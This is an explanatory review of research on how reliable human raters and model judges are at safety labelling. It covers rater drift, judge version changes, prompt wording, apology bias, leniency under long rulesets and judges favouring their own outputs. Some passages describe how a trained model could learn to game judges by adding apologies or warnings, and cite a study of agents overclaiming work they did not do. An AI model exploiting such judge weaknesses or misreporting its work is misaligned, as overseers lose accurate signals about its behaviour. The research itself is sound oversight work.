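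Raters changed 25.6% of their own offence labels when they labelled the texts again, and any two raters disagreed on 31.7%. If everyone had the same settled view of every text but departed from it at random 15% of the time, each person would change about a quarter of their labels, and any two people would disagree on about a quarter. On these texts, inconsistency within individuals could therefore account for most of the apparent disagreement between them. The figures probably overstate the problem for ordinary material, because the researchers chose texts that earlier annotators had disagreed about. Some of the 16 raters may also have been careless.

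Abercrombie and colleagues hoped that repeated labels would also show why people disagree. They reasoned that raters who contradict each other but not themselves should differ in outlook, while raters who also contradict themselves are probably reading an ambiguous text. To check this, two researchers marked each text as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Their marks did not match the patterns of agreement, and on the offence task the two researchers barely agreed (κ = 0.26). Repeated labels can measure how inconsistent a rater is, but so far they don't explain why raters disagree.

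Raters are least consistent when they see little difference between two answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers and repeated the comparisons three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. When they had at first found one answer only slightly better, they preferred it again in 17 of 29 comparisons (59%), not far from chance. The researchers then tested their models only on strong preferences.

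Moral choices follow the same pattern. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the questions twice in every session. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions went against their usual answer 6 to 20% of the time. They were most consistent when seven facts favoured one patient and one favoured the other. These numbers can't be compared directly with the worse-looking ones for offensive language, because they measure how often people depart from their usual answer, not how often two answers differ. A person who departs from a usual answer 20% of the time will give two different answers to a repeated question about 32% of the time.

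Evidence on harm ratings is less direct. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compared the scores each annotator gave to similar prompts in two public datasets that include safety questions. The typical annotator's scores were at least 15 points apart on roughly a third of these pairs in one dataset and on more than half in the other. Similar prompts can deserve different scores, so some of these gaps are probably justified.

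None of the four studies had people judge catastrophic outputs. If such outputs are mostly clear cases, raters' verdicts on them should be more consistent over time than these results suggest.

### When failures become rare

Successful safety training makes unacceptable outputs rarer. Psychologists have found that when the thing people are looking for becomes rarer, their verdicts change even on items that stay the same, and the change can go in either direction.

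Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. For some participants, the share of dots from the blue half of the range began to fall after 200 trials, from 50% to 6%. By the end, these participants were calling dots blue that they had rejected at the start. Participants who saw a constant share of blue dots kept the same standard. The effect persisted when participants were warned that blue dots would become rarer, when they were told to be consistent, and when they were paid for following that instruction. When the researchers made blue dots more common instead, people called fewer dots blue.

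The researchers then tested more complex concepts. People judged 800 computer-generated faces, and as threatening faces became rare, they began to judge more of the neutral ones as threatening. In the experiment closest to safety labelling, participants played members of an ethics board and decided whether to allow each of 240 proposed scientific studies. Unethical proposals became rarer after the first 96, and participants then rejected more of the ambiguous proposals than they had at the beginning.

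A safety rater who behaved like this would raise more false alarms as the model improved, and might not notice the improvement. Levari and colleagues suggest that people working to reduce a problem can miss their own success because they keep finding the problem in milder cases.

In visual search, people make the opposite error and miss more targets when targets are rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of searches that contained a target from 50% to 1%, and the share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30%, as *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts. In safety labelling, these misses would be false passes. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found the same effect in radiologists and airport screeners, so training does not prevent it.

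Some of these misses come from haste. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that people respond faster when targets are rare, and miss far fewer of them when they can correct an answer. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute most misses to drifting attention. Both explanations would fit an annotator who has clicked through several hundred harmless answers in a row.

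*Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) explains why the two lines of research disagree. Participants did the dot task twice, once with feedback after each answer and once without, while the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10%. They widened their idea of blue without feedback and narrowed it with feedback. Their ability to tell the colours apart hardly changed in either case, so the shift was in their threshold for saying "blue".

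Lyu and colleagues explain this by what people can keep track of. Without feedback, people know only how often they have said yes, and may start saying it more when they notice they are saying it less often. People who get feedback learn that most of their mistakes are now false alarms, so they become more cautious about saying yes. This caution can last after the feedback stops. In a second experiment, with rounded and bumpy shapes, people who had the feedback round first did not widen their concept in the round without it.

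Safety annotators seldom find out right away whether a verdict was correct, since theirs may be the only one. When they judge short answers one at a time, the widening concept should therefore be the stronger effect, causing more false alarms on borderline outputs. Missed failures should be the main error where supervisors keep correcting annotators for flagging too much, or where a rater has to search for the failure, as in the log of an AI agent that has taken thousands of actions. The same person could make both errors, flagging mild rudeness in a chat and overlooking one dangerous command in a log. These predictions are extrapolated from experiments on dots, shapes, faces, luggage and short research proposals, not AI outputs.

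A model judge that reads each output in a fresh session has no memory of how many it has flagged, so falling prevalence can't shift its standard in the same way. It could still learn a shifted standard if a developer retrained it on labels from people whose standard had changed.

### Standards that change during grading

People also revise their standards because they have learned something. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) calls this criteria drift. In the study, developers who wrote criteria for grading a language model's outputs kept changing those criteria as they read the outputs, because reading helped them work out what they wanted. The researchers compare this to teachers who adjust a marking scheme after seeing which mistakes students make, then regrade. They conclude that people should refine criteria while grading, and reassess earlier outputs after each revision. Training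 methods that treat expert labels as settled from the start don't allow for these revisions.

It is hard to know whether a revised standard is better. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), experts and lay users set criteria, then revised them after seeing outputs. They added criteria, but some of their earlier themes faded, perhaps because concrete examples narrowed their attention. The researchers could not tell how much of the change was real drift and how much was a reaction to the particular outputs shown.

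The distinction matters for a model in training because its outputs next month will differ from this month's. For example, the DICES raters disagreed about friendly follow-up questions on harmful topics. A rater who first sees a reply with such a question in March, and decides that it is unacceptable, has a better standard from then on. But if the rater focuses on follow-up questions and stops looking for other problems, the new standard may suit only the March model.

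Organisations also change their rules deliberately, as OpenAI did when it moved from hard refusals to safe completions. A careful partial answer to a risky question fails under a rule that requires refusal, but can pass under a rule that prohibits only answers that are themselves unsafe. Both verdicts are correct under the rule in force at the time. A rule change has a date and a text, so a developer can find the labels that came before it and decide which to redo. This is harder when an annotator becomes stricter about something like sarcasm, because nobody records when that happens.

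### When a provider updates the judge

A hosted model used as a judge can change even when the developer keeps the same prompt. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) measured the effect of such changes in peer review by giving twenty commercial models the same instructions for reviewing papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. On the main sample of about two dozen papers, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, rated 82% as worth accepting, while Opus 5.5, released in September, rated 12% that way. Human reviewers rated 31% as worth accepting.

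The drop also appeared in larger samples. Between those two versions of Opus, the share of papers on the accept side fell by 52 percentage points on 183 randomly drawn submissions, and between two versions of Gemini it fell by 53 points on 60. Running the same version twice switched at most five papers in the main sample between the accept and reject sides, so chance variation can't explain the gap. Guo also told both Opus versions that the conference accepts about 30% of submissions. The older version then accepted more papers, the newer version's acceptance rate did not change, and the gap widened to 79 points. OpenAI's models had low acceptance rates in every generation, between 0 and 29%.

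Part of the change in Opus came from closer reading. Guo stripped the scores from both versions' reviews and had each version rate the remaining text. Replacing the older version's critique with the newer one's lowered the accept share by 35 points. The newer critiques, rewritten in neutral language, listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, against 12 for the older ones. When another model checked a sample against the papers, it found support for 83% of the weaknesses the newer version listed and 87% of those the older version listed, so the newer version was mostly finding real faults. A safety judge that became more thorough might likewise flag more outputs for good reasons, but compared with last month's verdicts, the model being judged would seem to have become less safe.

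A new version of a judge model may be stricter or more lenient than the old one. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had successive versions of three open-weight models score the same research proposals. Qwen became more lenient. Gemma became stricter on test cases the researchers had constructed, but not clearly so on the wider pool. The new version of Mistral gave the same score to 93% of the proposals, although it still wrote specific comments on each. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), which used essays, all five version changes made the judge stricter or more lenient, and the direction varied even within one provider's models.

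The one direct measurement on a safety judge is much more reassuring. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) used Jev, a commercial judge that returns only a probability that a response is harmful, to train other models. The researchers scored 4,324 items with Jev versions 1.13.0 and 1.14.0, and the verdicts agreed on 98.2 to 99.3% of items, depending on the dataset. But these versions differ by a small update to a specialised product, whereas Guo compared general models released months apart. Peer reviewers also judge merit on a continuous scale, and many papers lie close to the acceptance threshold.

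Jev's mistakes were as stable across versions as its correct verdicts. On one test set with human labels, the old version confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful responses, and the new version confidently passed 29. A developer who checked only whether the two versions agreed would have missed these errors.

Providers can change a model without giving it a new version number. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) reports that in the spring of 2026 OpenAI let customers keep using a fixed, dated snapshot of a model, while Anthropic and Google did not. But even a dated snapshot may change. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used a dated GPT-4o endpoint to study how an evaluator shapes the preferences of AI agents. One effect appeared in all eight runs in May and in none of the eight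 in June. The researchers infer that the provider had updated the model without announcing it, but they stress that this is a single case.

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found something similar in moral verdicts. Between June and August, one component of a fixed model's bias halved while a related component stayed exactly the same, so a single summary figure could have hidden the change. The share of runs in which the model reasoned at length also rose, from 59% in June to 100% in the closest configuration the researchers could later recover. The researchers conclude that a provider can change how it serves a model without changing the weights, and that customers have no setting to prevent this.

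### Pooling labels across months

Developers often collect safety labels over many months and train on all of them together. If the rater drifts during that time, the same behaviour can get different labels depending on when it was judged. In Guo's main sample, the older Opus judged 15 of 22 papers acceptable that the newer one judged unacceptable. A training set that included both versions' verdicts would have conflicting labels for those 15 papers.

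Whether a developer can repair such a set depends on what changed. Zhang and Yang describe the score that judge version v gives to item x as

s_v(x) = g_v(w_v · z(x) + b_v)

Here z(x) stands for the judge's assessment of the item on each criterion, w_v for the weight of each criterion, b_v for general leniency, and g_v for the step that turns the total into a score. An update can change any of these:

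- If only b_v changes, every item moves in the same direction and their order stays the same. The developer can convert old scores into new ones.
- If the balance of w_v changes, some items swap places. No formula applied to the old scores can recover the new order, so the judge has to score the old items again.
- If g_v flattens, nearly everything gets the same score, as with Mistral. The developer should not use the new judge for that task.

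Real updates change both how lenient a model is and how it ranks items. Qwen's update mainly changed its leniency, but 37% of the proposals in its top 30% were also replaced by others. Opus 4.6 and 5.5 ranked 57 papers in a broadly similar order (correlation 0.73), but they agreed less than two runs of the same version did (0.87 or higher). Zhang and Yang found that a single conversion formula could correct the average score but removed less than 8% of the variation in how individual items had shifted. Yes-or-no labels are even harder to correct because they don't record how close an output was to the cutoff.

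Drift can also teach a model a preference that no rater held. Suppose a rater becomes stricter about everything, flagging 20% of borderline answers in January and 50% in June, and that the January model opened its borderline answers with a warning while the June model didn't. In the pooled data, answers with a warning have a flag rate of 20% and answers without one have a rate of 50%. A model trained on these labels can learn that adding a warning makes approval more likely, even though the rater ignored the warnings. The drift produces a systematic error because the model's style and the rater's strictness changed over the same months. Training against a live judge avoids the pooled dataset, but updating the judge halfway through the run would change the reward for the same behaviour.

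Keswani and colleagues have the closest evidence on what unstable labels do to a trained model. They fitted simple models to each person's kidney choices and tested them on that person's other answers. For people whose choices and apparent decision rules were both unstable, error rates were 5 to 16% higher and grew over time.

Using only recent labels would help if later verdicts are better. Keswani and colleagues doubt that they always are, because a person may change their verdict after reflection or because they are tired. Some of their participants considered fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. They may have realised which facts mattered or found a quicker way through the questions, and their recorded choices would look the same in either case.

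## How much does a model judge's verdict depend on the way it is asked?

A model judge's verdicts can vary even when the model is unchanged. Judges that see the same output again under the same instructions repeat their safety verdict more than nine times in ten. Rewording the instructions changes additional verdicts for most judges, and the style of the output can also change verdicts. The number of rules a judge applies at once has the largest effect. Judges find fewer violations of a rule when it is one of 57 than when they see it alone.

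### The same question twice

A language model writes its verdict one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and software picks one. Suppose a judge gives "unsafe" a probability of 60% and "safe" 40%. If the software picks at random according to those probabilities, two runs on the same output will disagree 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). When a judge writes out its reasoning before its verdict, the software makes hundreds of these random picks along the way.

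*Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) measured how consistently models judge text quality when given the same prompt repeatedly. Three open-weight models each judged three times, with the same settings, whether summaries were faithful to the original articles. Agreement between a model's own runs (alpha) was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen 3. The models were less consistent when picking the better of two chatbot conversations. Even Qwen 3 gave the same answer in all three runs only 61.3% of the time.

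The usual remedy is to set the temperature to zero, which makes the software always take the most likely token. This reduces the variation but does not remove it. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the rate at which verdicts flipped between runs fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. GPT-4.1-mini still gave inconsistent verdicts on 7 of 29 questions, and on one of them its verdicts split evenly.

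Rounding probably explains the remaining variation. A server handles many customers' requests together, and the mix of requests can change the order in which the computer adds up numbers. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 comes to 100 if each step rounds back down, but to 101 if the two small numbers are added first. Such differences can change a verdict only when "safe" and "unsafe" are almost equally likely. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, explain the variation across their reruns this way. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, treats rounding as a hypothesis, having measured the flips but not their cause. In ten temperature-zero runs on a benchmark of answer quality, Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped 0.13% of its verdicts and Gemini 2.5 Pro flipped 4.9%. Gemini's flip rate was about 40% on the items where its verdict ever changed, so on most items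 its verdict never changed.

Safety verdicts are similarly steady. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) asked judges whether AI agents had broken a written safety policy, running each prompt three times at temperature zero. Two runs of the same prompt gave different verdicts in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 6.8% for GPT-5.4-mini. A judge would produce the higher figure if it chose between two verdicts at random, with equal odds, on 13.6% of cases and was fully consistent on the rest. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant had eleven judges pick the safer of two answers and found that between 0 and 5.7% of votes changed on a rerun.

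*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) comes closer to the deception that worst-case proposals address. Claude Opus 4.8 judged 774 runs in which an agent had not gone through all the relevant files, deciding whether the agent admitted the gap in its report, left it out, or claimed work it hadn't done. It judged each run eight times. All eight verdicts agreed for 91.1% of the runs, and a single verdict matched the majority 97.7% of the time, though a judge can be this consistent and still be wrong about honesty. People who labelled offensive texts twice, two weeks apart, repeated only about three quarters of their labels, but those texts were chosen for being contentious.

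### Rewording the instructions

A developer has to write the judge's instructions somehow, and many wordings mean the same thing. To see whether the choice matters, Weng and colleagues rewrote a safety policy without changing its content. Some rewrites altered the sentence structure, some swapped in synonyms ("is prohibited from" for "must not"), and some moved the exceptions into a section at the front. Three annotators had to agree that each rewrite kept the same scope, exceptions, threshold for a violation and so on. The researchers then subtracted the variation that occurs anyway:

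excess flips = share of verdicts that change after a rewrite − share that change on an identical rerun

They also replaced the strict policy with a lenient one covering the same risks, which ought to change verdicts.

| Judge | Changed on identical rerun | Excess flips after equivalent rewrite | Changed from strict to lenient policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 32% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 35% |
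| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | 59% |

GPT-5.4-mini changed 7 to 9% of its verdicts after each kind of equivalent rewrite, but it changed almost as many when the prompt was rerun unchanged, so subtracting the rerun rate leaves few excess flips. GPT-5.6 Sol, the only frontier-scale model in the group, was no less stable under rewrites than under reruns. DeepSeek-V3.2 did worst when the exceptions moved to the front, with 9.1% excess flips.

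In Weng and colleagues' study, the judges clearly responded to the content of the policy. For every judge, the lenient policy changed more than four times as many verdicts as the equivalent rewrites did, and all but one of the 516 changes went from unsafe to safe. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that judges react about as strongly to cosmetic changes of policy as to real ones.

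A better reason for concern is that rewrites also changed verdicts on clear cases, where strict and lenient human labels agreed, whereas reruns mostly change close calls. On the clear cases alone, excess flips were 3.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 3.7% for DeepSeek-V3.2, about the same as on the full sample. In one of these cases, an agent had correctly refused an illegal request. The judge called this unsafe in all three reruns, but safe once the exceptions came first, although none of them applied.

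When Weng and colleagues added version numbers and review notes to the policy, 2.5 to 10.5% of verdicts flipped, mostly from safe to unsafe. They suggest that the judges took the official-looking notes as a sign of strictness.

Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, found a similar pattern with one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and twelve prompts that shared a definition of harm. The prompts came in four formats with three wordings each. The judge rated six models' answers to 400 harmful requests. It called between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's answers harmful, depending on the prompt. In every format, it called the most DeepSeek V3 answers harmful under the third wording, though the wordings differed only slightly. For example, one version of the third wording called the judge a "seasoned content safety specialist", while the first called it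 a "senior AI safety evaluator".

Most of the swing came from copyright, where the harmful rate for the six models together varied by 39.6 percentage points. No other category varied by more than 5.4 points. However, the judge called few answers harmful in the categories covering grave harms, so even a small swing there could change the count of failures a great deal. For chemical and biological requests, the average harmful rate was 5.5% and the swing was 4.3 points. Zhang had no human labels, so it's unclear from the study whether the strict wording caught more real failures or raised more false alarms.

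### The style of the answer

The judge's instructions stay fixed during training, but the model being trained can change how its answers sound. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested whether such changes affect safety verdicts. They paired each answer with a copy that differed only in a feature irrelevant to safety and asked the judge which was safer, so the correct verdict was always a tie.

Nine of the eleven judges preferred the copy with apologetic phrasing, by net margins of 39 to 97 percentage points. One judge had almost no preference, and one preferred the copy without the apology. Wordiness had much less effect. Most judges that were affected by it rated the wordier copy as less safe, the opposite of the bias towards length that earlier research found in judgments of quality.

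These figures exaggerate the effect in ordinary use, because a judge comparing two near-identical texts has nothing else to base a verdict on. When Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant compared answers from different models, apologetic phrasing shifted a model's win rate by at most 15 points and wordiness by at most 2.5. The order of the two answers shifted it by up to 29 points, but a developer can cancel that effect by asking twice, with the order reversed the second time.

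The likely cause is that models often apologise when they refuse a dangerous request, so a judge can learn from the data to treat an apology as a sign of safety. Checking the judge against human labels may not reveal this. If most of the safe answers in the test set contain an apology, a judge that relies on apologies will agree with people very often. In this study, judges that agreed more with human raters were not reliably less affected by style.

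The judges dated from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may do better. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) tested some later models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on answers to harmful requests. On one benchmark, the judges gave the expected verdict on 68% of unaltered copies, but on only 50 to 62% after changes to blank lines, spacing or indentation. On a second benchmark, the figure was 83% for unaltered copies and 58% for paraphrases, while layout had little effect. Each test used only about ten answers, so a ten-point gap amounts to roughly one answer per judge. The results still suggest that sensitivity to style has not disappeared. Vishnubhotla and colleagues' paraphrases and translations also changed some verdicts, by amounts that depended heavily on the judge.

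### One rule or fifty-seven

Written specifications for language models now contain dozens of rules, so a developer must choose whether to show a judge one rule at a time or the whole document. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* that this choice has a large effect on the verdict.

The researchers simplified the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, into a list of 57 rules. Some concern safety, such as "Do not encourage self-harm", and others manner, such as "Be warm". Six judges, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, assessed 500 exchanges between people and chatbots. Each judge checked every exchange against the whole list in one call, and also against each rule in a separate call. The researchers repeated every call five times and averaged the results to reduce the effect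 of chance variation between runs.

A judge can answer that there was a violation (1), that there was none (0), or that it is unsure (½). Let C be the ruleset, cᵢ one rule in it, and Y(s) a verdict on exchange s. The judge is inconsistent on s if

Y_C(s) ≠ max over i of Y_cᵢ(s)

Taking the maximum treats a violation of any rule as a violation of the whole ruleset. If the judge finds no clear violation but is unsure about one rule, it should be unsure about the ruleset too.

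In one exchange, a parent asked for a plain yes or no on whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old. The chatbot replied that it is generally considered safe, suggested a dose, and added that in the parent's place it would probably try it for a few weeks. Given only the rule against regulated advice, Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation, because the reply recommended a medication for a particular child. A violation is scored 1, so the maximum over the separate calls is 1 regardless of the verdicts on the other 56 rules. Given all 57 rules at once, the judge classed the reply's failure to suggest asking a paediatrician as a minor concern and found no violation, which is scored 0. The two scores differ, so the judge is inconsistent on this exchange.

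With two randomly chosen rules, the judges were inconsistent on roughly 10 to 30% of exchanges, and with all 57 they were inconsistent on 40 to 80%.

Part of this rise would happen even if judges read every rule the same way in both settings. If each separate call independently has a 2% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 4% with two rules and 68% with 57. A judge that then correctly finds no violation when given the full list contradicts its own false alarm, which counts as an inconsistency. The rise in inconsistency is therefore weak evidence that context changes how judges read a rule.

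Comparing single rules gives much stronger evidence, because nothing accumulates across rules. Liao and colleagues compared how often a judge found a violation of each rule when it was given that rule alone and when it was given the full list. Depending on the judge, the rate changed significantly for 37 to 45 of the 57 rules, nearly always towards leniency.

Many of the largest shifts were on rules of style, such as "Be concise and conversational", where leniency does little harm. But the judges also became more lenient on some of the 20 rules that the Model Spec ranks highest and allows nobody to override, including staying within an agreed scope of autonomy and trying to prevent imminent harm. All six judges were less likely to find a violation of the rule against pursuing objectives other than those the model was given, which is the closest of the 57 rules to the malign failures that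 concern Christiano. But a chatbot can break this rule without competently pursuing a hidden goal, so the shift is only indirect evidence about such failures. For several of the most serious rules, such as the ban on sexual content involving minors, there were too few violations to measure any shift.

Liao and colleagues tested whether judges find violations but overlook them when combining 57 findings into an overall verdict. They required judges to write a verdict on every rule before the overall one. The overall verdict almost always matched the judge's own list, so the judges could combine findings correctly. The verdicts in the list, however, differed from those given in separate calls. Writing the list did not reliably improve consistency, which rose for three judges and fell for two.

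Judges may reason less about each rule when they have many to apply. In another exchange, a chatbot told someone who was slightly drunk to take the wheel from a drunker driver. When GPT-OSS-120B was shown only the rule against encouraging illegal behaviour, it considered both sides of whether driving while "buzzed" is illegal and concluded that the rule had been broken. When shown all the rules, it dealt with this one in two short sentences. Liao and colleagues don't claim to have isolated the cause. They reduced the inconsistency both by training the judge and by rewriting the rules, which suggests that the judges and the rules both contribute to it.

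The gap matters for training because methods that use written rules usually collect a separate verdict on each rule and combine the verdicts into a reward. If a developer trained a model that way and then tested it with a judge that reads the whole document, the test would pass some answers that training had penalised. The developer might also switch to the whole document during training, since one call costs much less than 57. The judge would then be more lenient even though the rules had not changed. Liao and colleagues did not train models under both arrangements, so nobody has yet measured how much the difference changes a trained model.

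### Can the other rules justify the leniency?

A rule can mean something different when it is read alongside other rules. In statutory interpretation, courts are expected to read a text as a whole, under the whole-text canon, and to treat its provisions as compatible where they can. Similarly, a model judge that sees only the rule "Be concise and conversational" may decide that a detailed reply breaks it. A judge that also sees "Be thorough but efficient", from the same list, might reasonably let the reply pass. If so, the verdict based on the full ruleset is correct, and the verdict based on the single rule is a false alarm.

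This seems a good defence of much of the leniency on style. It also exposes a weakness in the definition of inconsistency, because when rules conflict, a judge that reads them one at a time will nearly always find one of them broken. The study has no correct verdicts to compare against, so it can't establish which setting is more accurate.

Liao and colleagues reply that legal systems handle such interactions explicitly. A statute lists its exceptions, and the US Constitution states that federal law prevails over state law. A judge model resolves the conflict within its reasoning, so a rule meant to be absolute can lose force without anyone deciding that it should.

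They also repeated the experiment with the Model Spec's ranking restored, so that lower rules give way to higher ones. If judges had been sensibly resolving conflicts between rules, stating the ranking should have made the two sets of verdicts agree. Agreement rose somewhat for three judges, fell for two, and stayed about the same for one. Even when the researchers ignored lower-ranked violations that judges missed when given the full ruleset, all six judges were inconsistent on at least 20% of exchanges, because they missed a violation of a top-ranked rule or found a violation that no separate call supported. Rules of style cannot excuse missing a top-ranked violation, because no lower-ranked rule may override a top-ranked one.

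The model judges' stated reasons don't fit the legal defence well either. A court that reads one provision narrowly because of another names that other provision. In the melatonin case, Claude Haiku 5.5 only called the problem minor and mentioned no competing rule. (Anthropic releases only summaries of this model's reasoning, so another rule may have played a part.) GPT-OSS-120B wrote only that the advice encouraged safe behaviour, though it could have argued that preventing an imminent crash outweighed the law on drink-driving.

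### Random or systematic?

The variation between identical runs is random error. It is most common on close calls, but nothing in these studies suggests that it favours one verdict, and averaging over repeated runs removes it. The averaged verdict may still be wrong in a way that depends on the answer. If a judge passes a dangerous answer in four runs out of ten, but in seven out of ten when the answer sounds apologetic, the increase is systematic and averaging does not remove it.

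Wording effects are systematic too, even when the developer chose the wording arbitrarily. During training, the same instructions apply to every answer, so if they make the judge miss a kind of problem, it misses that problem every time. Rerunning the judge can't reveal this error, because each rerun repeats the same wording. If the developer drew a fresh equivalent wording for every verdict, much of this error would become random.

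Style has a systematic effect on the verdict, and this effect is the easiest for the model being trained to learn because the model controls its own style. It could learn to add apologies in the same way as the opening warnings described earlier.

The leniency that comes with a long ruleset is also systematic. In Liao and colleagues' data, the shift was large for some rules and undetectable for others. A model trained against such a judge could learn which rules the judge still enforces. A developer could mostly correct a uniform shift by making the overall threshold stricter, but that would not restore the rules the judge has stopped enforcing.

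## Do model judges favour their own outputs and share each other's mistakes?

Many model judges are more likely to pass a failed output when it is their own, even on criteria that a computer program can check. The effect varies widely between judges, and researchers disagree about how much of it arises because the judge wrote the output. Judges from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. In one study, the votes of nine judges carried about as much information as two independent votes. Most of this evidence comes from tests of correctness or quality, and there is little on safety verdicts.

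### Favouritism or good judgment?

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs, or those of its model family, more leniently than their quality warrants. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out that studies often compared the scores a judge gave its own outputs with the scores it gave other models' outputs, but a judge's own outputs can score higher just because they are better.

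Questions with checkable answers make it possible to tell the two apart. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had eleven models answer maths problems, factual questions and programming tasks, then compare their own answers with those of seven other models. They looked at cases where exactly one of the two answers was correct, and calculated two rates:

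- legitimate share = times the judge picked itself and was right ÷ times it picked itself
- harmful rate = times the judge picked itself although the other answer was right ÷ times the other answer was right

On maths, Qwen2.5-72B had a legitimate share of about 97% and a harmful rate of 86%. Both can be true of a model that is seldom wrong. Suppose it is right in 96 cases out of 100, and picks its own answer in all of those and in 86% of the other four. It then picks its own answer about 99 times and is right in 96 of them. Despite its high legitimate share, this judge would miss most of its own failures, which an overseer needs to catch. In general, the stronger models in the study made fewer mistakes but were more likely to pick their own answer when it was wrong.

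### Does authorship matter?

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found early evidence that model judges favour text because they recognise it as their own. The researchers showed models pairs of news summaries and asked them which was better and, separately, which they had written. GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. The researchers also trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, and the better a model became at this, the more it preferred its own summaries. The researchers did not regard this correlation as proof that recognition causes the preference.

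Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested a simpler explanation. A judge that got a question wrong may be unable to tell a right answer from a wrong one, whoever wrote them. They replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, and checked how often the judge favoured that answer over the right one. On factual questions, Qwen2.5-72B favoured its own wrong answers with an average probability of 62.0% and other models' wrong answers with 42.7%, so only the difference of 19.3 points counts as self-preference.

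Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained after this correction. None remained in a rerun of the summary experiments. On one of the two news datasets, GPT-4 favoured its own inferior summaries with a probability of 47.2%, compared with 70.0% for other models' inferior summaries. That result rests on 104 summaries, and another model, GPT-5, decided which were inferior. On other tasks, some larger models still clearly favoured their own outputs.

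The correction helps explain the bias but matters less for training. If a judge sides with a model's wrong answer 62% of the time, training wrongly rewards that answer 62% of the time, whether the cause is who wrote the answer or how hard the question is.

### One criterion at a time

Chen and colleagues asked judges to choose between two answers. Safety training more often uses a verdict on a single output, sometimes one rule at a time. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested twelve judges on this kind of task in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asking each judge whether an output met a given criterion.

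Two of their benchmarks have objective answers. IFEval contains 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as "no commas". For LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the judges had to say whether a piece of code would pass each of 5,685 tests. The researchers then looked only at outputs that had failed a criterion:

self-preference ratio = false-pass rate on the judge's own outputs ÷ average false-pass rate on unrelated models' outputs

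The ratio is the share of its own failures that a judge passes, divided by the share of other models' failures that it passes. A judge that passes 15% of its own failures and 10% of other models' failures has a ratio of 1.5, while a judge that is equally lenient to all models has a ratio of 1. The table shows the largest judge from each of five families. The "panel vote" column gives the ratio for each model's code when all five judges vote.

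| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | LiveCodeBench, panel vote | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 4.18 | 1.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 1.29 | 0.93 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.03 | 0.41 | 1.10 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 1.12 |

On IFEval, eleven of the twelve judges had ratios above 1, but the researchers count only two of these as statistically significant. The effect was clearer on LiveCodeBench, where six judges were over 50% more likely to pass their own failures than other models'. GPT-5's ratio of 20 overstates the problem, because its verdicts were 97% accurate overall. A judge that almost never passes other models' failures can have a high ratio even if it passes only a modest number of its own.

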